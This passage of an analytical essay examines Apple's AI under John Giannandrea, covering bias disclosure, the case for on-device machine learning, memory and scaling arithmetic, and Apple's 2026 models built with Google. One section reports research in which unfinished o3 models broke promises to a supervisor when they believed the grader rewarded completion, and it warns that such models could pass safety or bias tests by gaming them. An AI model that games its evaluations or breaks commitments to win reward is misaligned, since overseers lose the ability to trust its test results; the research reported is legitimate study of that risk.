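Giannandrea oversaw Apple's models until December 2025, so it is fair to apply his standard to the company's documents. In its technical report on the models behind Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features, Apple (2025) says it used web pages, licensed material, public datasets and synthetic data. It gives some quantities, including more than 10 billion pairs of images and text from the web. It also includes "Algorithmic Biases and Stereotypes" among 58 subcategories of sensitive content, and describes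 building datasets to reduce stereotypes in different cultures. The chapters on evaluation and responsible AI give scores for general knowledge and mathematics but none for bias.

In January, Apple (2026) published a summary of its training data, which it put at trillions of data points. The summary dates the collection of text to 2018 and of images to 2020. It names no individual dataset, and it describes filters for spam, profanity and poor quality but no search for bias. In June, two months after Giannandrea left, Apple announced a new generation of models built with Google. The announcement has one paragraph on training data and a promise to "avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases". It reports human graders' ratings of the models on qualities such as truthfulness, but no results on bias.

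These documents disclose much less than Giannandrea asked for in 2017. They describe the kinds of data Apple used, but readers cannot check that data for hidden bias. Apple may check for bias privately, and Giannandrea may not have made the final decision about what it published. The stakes are also lower, since a poor summary of a text message does less damage than a wrong decision about bail.

Outsiders have begun testing the models anyway. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), a study of the servers that handle Apple's larger AI requests, compared Apple's AI with ChatGPT on a moral foundations test, which measures the weight given to values such as fairness and loyalty. It found that the two differed ideologically and that Apple's answers appeared non-ideological. That is mildly reassuring, but a model can give balanced answers about values and still serve some groups worse,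 and an average score can hide the gap. According to the literature review *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*, image-reading systems in radiology and dermatology sometimes do worse for patients with darker skin even when their overall accuracy looks high.

### Bias and other dangers

Giannandrea had good reasons to give bias priority in 2017. Courts and hospitals were already using scores that could harm people. Researchers can measure bias in a working system, adjust the system and measure again, which nobody could do with a superintelligence that did not exist. Bias also got little attention, and MIT Technology Review cited experts who warned that almost no one was trying to find or correct it.

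Others also ranked bias as a greater concern than superhuman AI. The AI researcher Richard Socher wrote *AI isn’t dangerous, but human bias is* (2019) for the World Economic Forum. The Forum's website now lists him as the founder of a company called Recursive Superintelligence. After a Senate hearing in May 2023, The Hill's *Worried about the dangers of AI?* argued that "superhuman" AI was getting an "outsized amount of airtime" while people largely ignored bias.

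These are good reasons to work on bias, but they do not make it the only real safety question. Time and money spent on one danger can leave less for another, but none of these writers shows that talk of superintelligence held back work on bias. Some dangers also come from the training objective and have little to do with prejudice in the data, and recent models provide evidence of this.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They further trained two copies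 of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the job and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

The models were unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

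The late version broke its promise about as often before it had any of the documents, so most of the change came from the belief that honesty is beneficial. The upward trend also varied between tests, and a model with safety training might behave differently. Removing prejudice from the training data would still not have fixed this fault, which appeared in a simpler form in the boat that scored points by spinning in circles.

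The health algorithm had a similar problem. Its makers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict medical costs, much as a laboratory wants honest work but trains a model to get high scores from a grader. In both cases the fault comes from measuring something other than what people want. The health algorithm was easier to fix because it had no representation of the people checking it, and a better target removed most of the bias. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may do well on a safety evaluation because it has worked out what the evaluation rewards. It could pass a test for racial bias in the same way, so even someone who considers bias the most important safety problem has a reason to care about reward-seeking.

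## 2020 to 2026: the case for running machine learning on Apple devices

Giannandrea and Borchers gave their joint interview in August 2020 to Samuel Axon of the technology site Ars Technica. Giannandrea defended on-device machine learning, which runs inference on the user's device instead of a remote server. AppleInsider's *Apple's John Giannandrea talks Apple Silicon, moving from Google to Apple* presents the interview as his reply to critics who thought Apple's insistence on privacy would keep the company from succeeding in AI.

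### The 2020 interview

When Axon asked where Apple used machine learning, Giannandrea named language translation, dictation, and new health features for sleep and hand washing. He then said it was hard to find a part of the iPhone's software that didn't use it, according to MacStories' *John Giannandrea on the Broad Reach of Machine Learning in Apple’s Products*. Borchers explained why Apple seldom used the term "machine learning" in its advertising: "Let's focus on what the benefit is, not how you got there."

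Giannandrea also said that after he joined Apple, he looked for the machine-learning team that worked on handwriting for the Pencil, the company's iPad stylus, and found that there wasn't one. Six Colors' *Apple’s AI chief on the critical nature of machine learning* credits him with driving the handwriting features that Apple released in 2020. Handwriting recognition is well suited to running on the device because a simple digit reader needs only a few thousand multiplications per character and the user expects to see the result at once.

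Apple's chips include the Neural Engine, a section built to run machine-learning models. Giannandrea said it was larger in an iPad than in a phone, and larger in a phone than in a watch. Developers use it through the Core ML toolkit, which works basically the same way on all these devices. He said suitable hardware had not existed five years earlier. He expected Apple's move to its own chips in Mac computers to give developers a common platform.

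A model that runs on the phone still needs training data, so Giannandrea's argument was about inference, not training. According to *Apple Kicks AI Into High Gear*, he said Apple collected and labelled some anonymised data, and asked users to donate more with prompts such as "Would you like to make Siri better?"

### Speed and the camera

Giannandrea argued for running machine learning on Apple devices on the grounds of speed, privacy, closeness to the data and accuracy. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others. To illustrate speed, he described a camera that helps the user choose when to take a picture. If a server made that decision, he said, the phone would have to "send every single frame to the server".

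The raw numbers are on his side. In high-definition colour video, each frame has 1920 × 1080 dots, each dot takes 24 bits, and there are usually 30 frames a second:

1920 × 1080 × 24 × 30 = 1,492,992,000 bits a second

That is about 1.5 gigabits a second, far more than an ordinary mobile connection can upload. In practice, an engineer would use standard compression, which reduces the video to roughly 5 to 10 megabits a second, and many phones can upload that much. The phone could also send small, blurry frames a few times a second, which might be enough to tell whether everyone's eyes are open. Using a server would therefore waste bandwidth, but bandwidth limits don't rule it out.

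Delay is a better argument for running the model on the phone. A new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, while a round trip over a mobile network often takes 50 milliseconds or more, not counting the server's processing time. The server's advice would therefore always be about a moment that had passed. For some purposes, the phone could avoid this by storing the last few seconds of frames and having the server pick the best one afterwards. That would not help with a live prompt to press the button, and neither approach would work without a signal.

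Giannandrea also mentioned exercise data and the accelerometer, the sensor that records a phone's movement. An accelerometer that takes 100 readings a second in three directions, at 16 bits each, produces 4,800 bits a second, about 300,000 times less than the raw video. A phone could upload that easily. The reasons to keep it on the device are that constant use of the radio drains the battery and that the data shows what the phone's owner is doing all day.

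### Privacy and closeness to the data

Privacy is the most convincing part of the case. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical account from June 2024, explains that data spread over millions of devices offers no central point to attack, and that researchers can inspect the devices' hardware and software. A conventional server has to decrypt a request before a large model can process it. The server's owner may promise not to keep the data, but outsiders generally cannot check, and a logging fault could save it by accident. Encrypted data can be processed without decrypting it, but Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an analysis by a security firm, says the technique does not yet scale to large language models.

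Besides protecting privacy, running machine learning on a phone may give it more data to work with, because people may let their own phone use information that they would never upload. At Apple's developer conference in June 2024, Giannandrea said the company's focus on privacy let it use so much personal information, according to AppleInsider (2024). The speakers gave the example of a parent asking how long it will take to get to a son's baseball game. A general chatbot does not know who the son is, where he is playing or whether the parent drives.

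When a question depends on a calendar entry, a small model that has the entry will answer more accurately than a large model that doesn't. On-device machine learning can be more accurate in this sense, but the advantage comes from the entry, and a large model that also had it would presumably answer at least as well.

### Accuracy and the size of the model

Giannandrea went further in 2020. He said he understood "this perception of bigger models in data centers somehow are more accurate", but called it "technically wrong". AppleInsider's account begins by saying that he called any processing of AI in data centres "technically wrong", but in the quotation he is talking about accuracy. Wituschek, in *Apple believes it is the leader in machine learning, even over Google*, also took him to mean that Apple's approach gave better accuracy as well as better privacy.

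The software developer Michael Tsai linked to the interview in *Why Apple Believes It's an AI Leader* (2020) and added three days later that it was "not clear why Giannandrea believes local models would be more accurate". In the published quotation, Giannandrea moves from accuracy to the benefits of staying close to the data without explaining why a smaller model would match a bigger one.

His sentence conflates where a model runs with how large it is. The same weights give practically the same answer on a phone and on a server, so he was right if he meant that a data centre adds no accuracy by itself. But people associate data centres with accuracy because servers can run models too large for a phone.

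Size matters little for some tasks. Once a small model detects hand washing almost every time, a larger one has almost nothing left to improve, and several of the features Giannandrea listed may have been of this kind. Language was different, and the evidence was already public. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which they trained models of many sizes and found a regular pattern:

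L = (C / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of weights, C is a constant and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The formula applies when training data and computing power do not limit the model's performance. Doubling the number of weights cuts the loss by roughly 5%, since 2^−0.076 is about 0.95. Going from 3 billion weights to 175 billion would cut it by about 27%.

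In May 2020 Brown, Mann and colleagues, also at OpenAI, described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. On a set of trivia questions, after seeing some examples, a smaller version with 2.7 billion weights, trained for comparison, got about 42% right and the full model about 71%. Three months later Giannandrea rejected the perception that bigger models are more accurate, but it was correct for language, which in 2016 he had called the great unsolved problem of computer science.

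In Pixel Envy's *John Giannandrea and Bob Borchers Explain Apple's Machine Learning Strategy*, Nick Heer wanted to know how Apple decides that a model is a success. His iPhone's automatic corrections seemed to have got worse after Apple changed the method behind them, but he could not tell whether the decline was real. Borchers wants the method to be invisible to customers, which may suit them, but it leaves them unable, like Heer, to tell whether a feature has got worse. A claim about accuracy needs published scores, and none of the independent accounts of the interview mentions any.

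### The memory limit

A phone has to hold a model's weights in working memory to run it quickly. The space they take is simple to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

Engineers usually train models with 16 bits per weight and can then round the weights to fewer bits, at some cost in quality.

| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
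| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB |
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| 175 billion | 350 GB | 87.5 GB | 43.75 GB |

The iPhone 15 Pro, which Apple released in 2023, has 8 GB of memory for everything it runs. A compressed model with 3 billion weights fits comfortably, but one the size of GPT-3 would not fit even at 2 bits per weight. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), leading phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to roughly 4 billion weights at 4 bits per weight by 2026.

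Speed imposes a similar limit, because an ordinary language model uses nearly all its weights to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Apple (2024) reported that its first device model, with about 3 billion weights at an average of 3.7 bits, produced 30 tokens a second on the iPhone 15 Pro. The weights take up about 1.4 GB, so the phone was reading roughly 42 GB a second. At that rate, the same model at 16 bits would produce about seven tokens a second. A model with 175 billion weights would produce about one a second, even at 2 bits per weight and with enough memory to hold it.

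### What Apple built in 2024 and 2025

Apple Intelligence, which the company announced in June 2024, soon tested the claim by pairing the model on the device with a larger one on Apple's servers. According to the Private Cloud Compute account, more sophisticated requests need "larger, more complex models in the cloud". Giannandrea explained at the conference that even the on-device features would run only on the newest iPhones because "the core foundational models require a huge amount of computing", as TechRadar's *"It is very early innings here," says Apple's Craig Federighi* (2024) reports. Siri could also pass some questions to ChatGPT.

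Private Cloud Compute is Apple's attempt to give those servers the privacy of a phone. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone picks out the personal data that the request needs.
2. It checks that the servers on offer are running software that Apple has listed in a public log, where researchers can inspect it.
3. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address.
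4. A server runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple left out the remote login and general-purpose logging that administrators normally use, so its staff have no ordinary way to look inside.

Trail of Bits called the design "exceptional" and thought it went beyond most other AI services. If the design works, it would weaken the privacy argument of 2020, because a server that keeps no user data threatens privacy much less than the servers Giannandrea had in mind. The argument would still apply in part, since users have to trust a long chain of hardware and software that few of them could check.

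In its 2025 technical report, Apple published the kind of scores that the 2020 interview lacked. It tested its models on multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects, on the same kind of questions in several languages, and on school mathematics in several languages:

| Model | General knowledge | Knowledge, several languages | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple device model, about 3 billion weights | 67.85 | 60.60 | 74.91 |
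| Apple server model | 80.20 | 74.60 | 87.09 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 85.70 | 84.00 | 90.30 |

The server model beat the device model by 12 to 14 points on every test. On phones the gap was wider still. Compressing the device model from 16 bits per weight to 2 lowered its general knowledge score from 67.8 to 64.4, while the server model, at 3.6 bits, fell only from 80.0 to 79.2. (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* disputes that Apple used a uniform 2 bits, and Apple does give 4 bits for the table that turns tokens into numbers.)

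Apple's device model scored five points higher on general knowledge than Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has more weights, so good training can make up for a modest difference in size. Apple recommends the device model for jobs such as summarising and pulling names out of text, and says it did not design it as a chatbot for general knowledge. A general knowledge test therefore probably exaggerates the model's disadvantage on those jobs. Even so, Apple's two models, which have much the same sources of data, show the pattern that Giannandrea had called technically wrong.

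The delays to Siri add little to this. Willison (2025) relayed Gurman's report that the postponed features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. The models may have been too weak, but AppleInsider, defending Giannandrea in December 2025, blamed the attempt to join new AI systems to the old Siri. A larger model might not have fixed that problem.

In the same article, AppleInsider argued that he had been right in 2020 and that Apple would be among the biggest winners in AI. Its evidence was that Apple kept to his plan of using the device where possible and a private server otherwise, and that iPhones outsold their rivals although Samsung and Google advertised their AI heavily. Sales are a reasonable sign that customers did not much mind Apple's slow progress in AI, but they do not measure accuracy. The plan also includes a larger model in a data centre for requests the phone cannot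 handle well.

### The 2026 models and Google's part in them

In January 2026, a joint statement published by Google (2026) said that the next Apple models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". After an evaluation, Apple had decided that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for them. The models followed in June, two for devices and three for servers.

The larger device model has 20 billion weights, which would take 5 GB even at 2 bits each. To save working memory, Apple keeps the whole model in flash memory, where a phone stores photos and apps. Flash is too slow to supply new weights for every token, so a small part of the model processes the user's request and selects the groups of weights, called experts, that seem most useful for it. The phone copies those into working memory, alongside a set of shared weights that it always uses, and changes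 the selection only occasionally. Between 1 and 4 billion weights are active at once, and 4 billion would take 1 GB at 2 bits each.

This strengthens Giannandrea's case considerably. Memory no longer strictly limits the size of a model on a device, and *Paging the Experts* (2026), which tests a similar method on an iPhone with a publicly available model, treats total size, active calculation and data movement as separate constraints. In Apple's tests of dictation, one of the features Giannandrea named in 2020, people preferred the new model to the old system by 44.7% to 17.6%. But according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026), Apple had released no benchmark results for the new models at their launch, only its own measurements of what people preferred.

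The server models also improved, apparently by more. Apple's graders preferred the new 3-billion-weight device model to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of text prompts and preferred the predecessor on 23.3%. For the main server model, the figures were 64.7% and 8.7%. Since the server model was already ahead in 2025, its lead over the device model probably grew, although this comparison leaves out the 20-billion-weight model.

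Apple uses its most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, for the hardest work, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that this work runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, under the same privacy rules as before. Apple also continues to run its own servers (InfoQ, 2026). Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that "we use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026).

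Google's models nevertheless helped Apple train the ones on the phone. Amar Subramanya, Giannandrea's successor, said Apple had refined both device models and two of the server models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), which cites MacRumors. This technique, distillation, trains a model to imitate a more capable one. Apple had also used it under Giannandrea. In 2024 it trained the device model to summarise using examples written by its larger server models, and in 2025 it trained the device model partly to match a larger model with 64 experts. Some of the phone models' accuracy therefore came from larger models in data centres.
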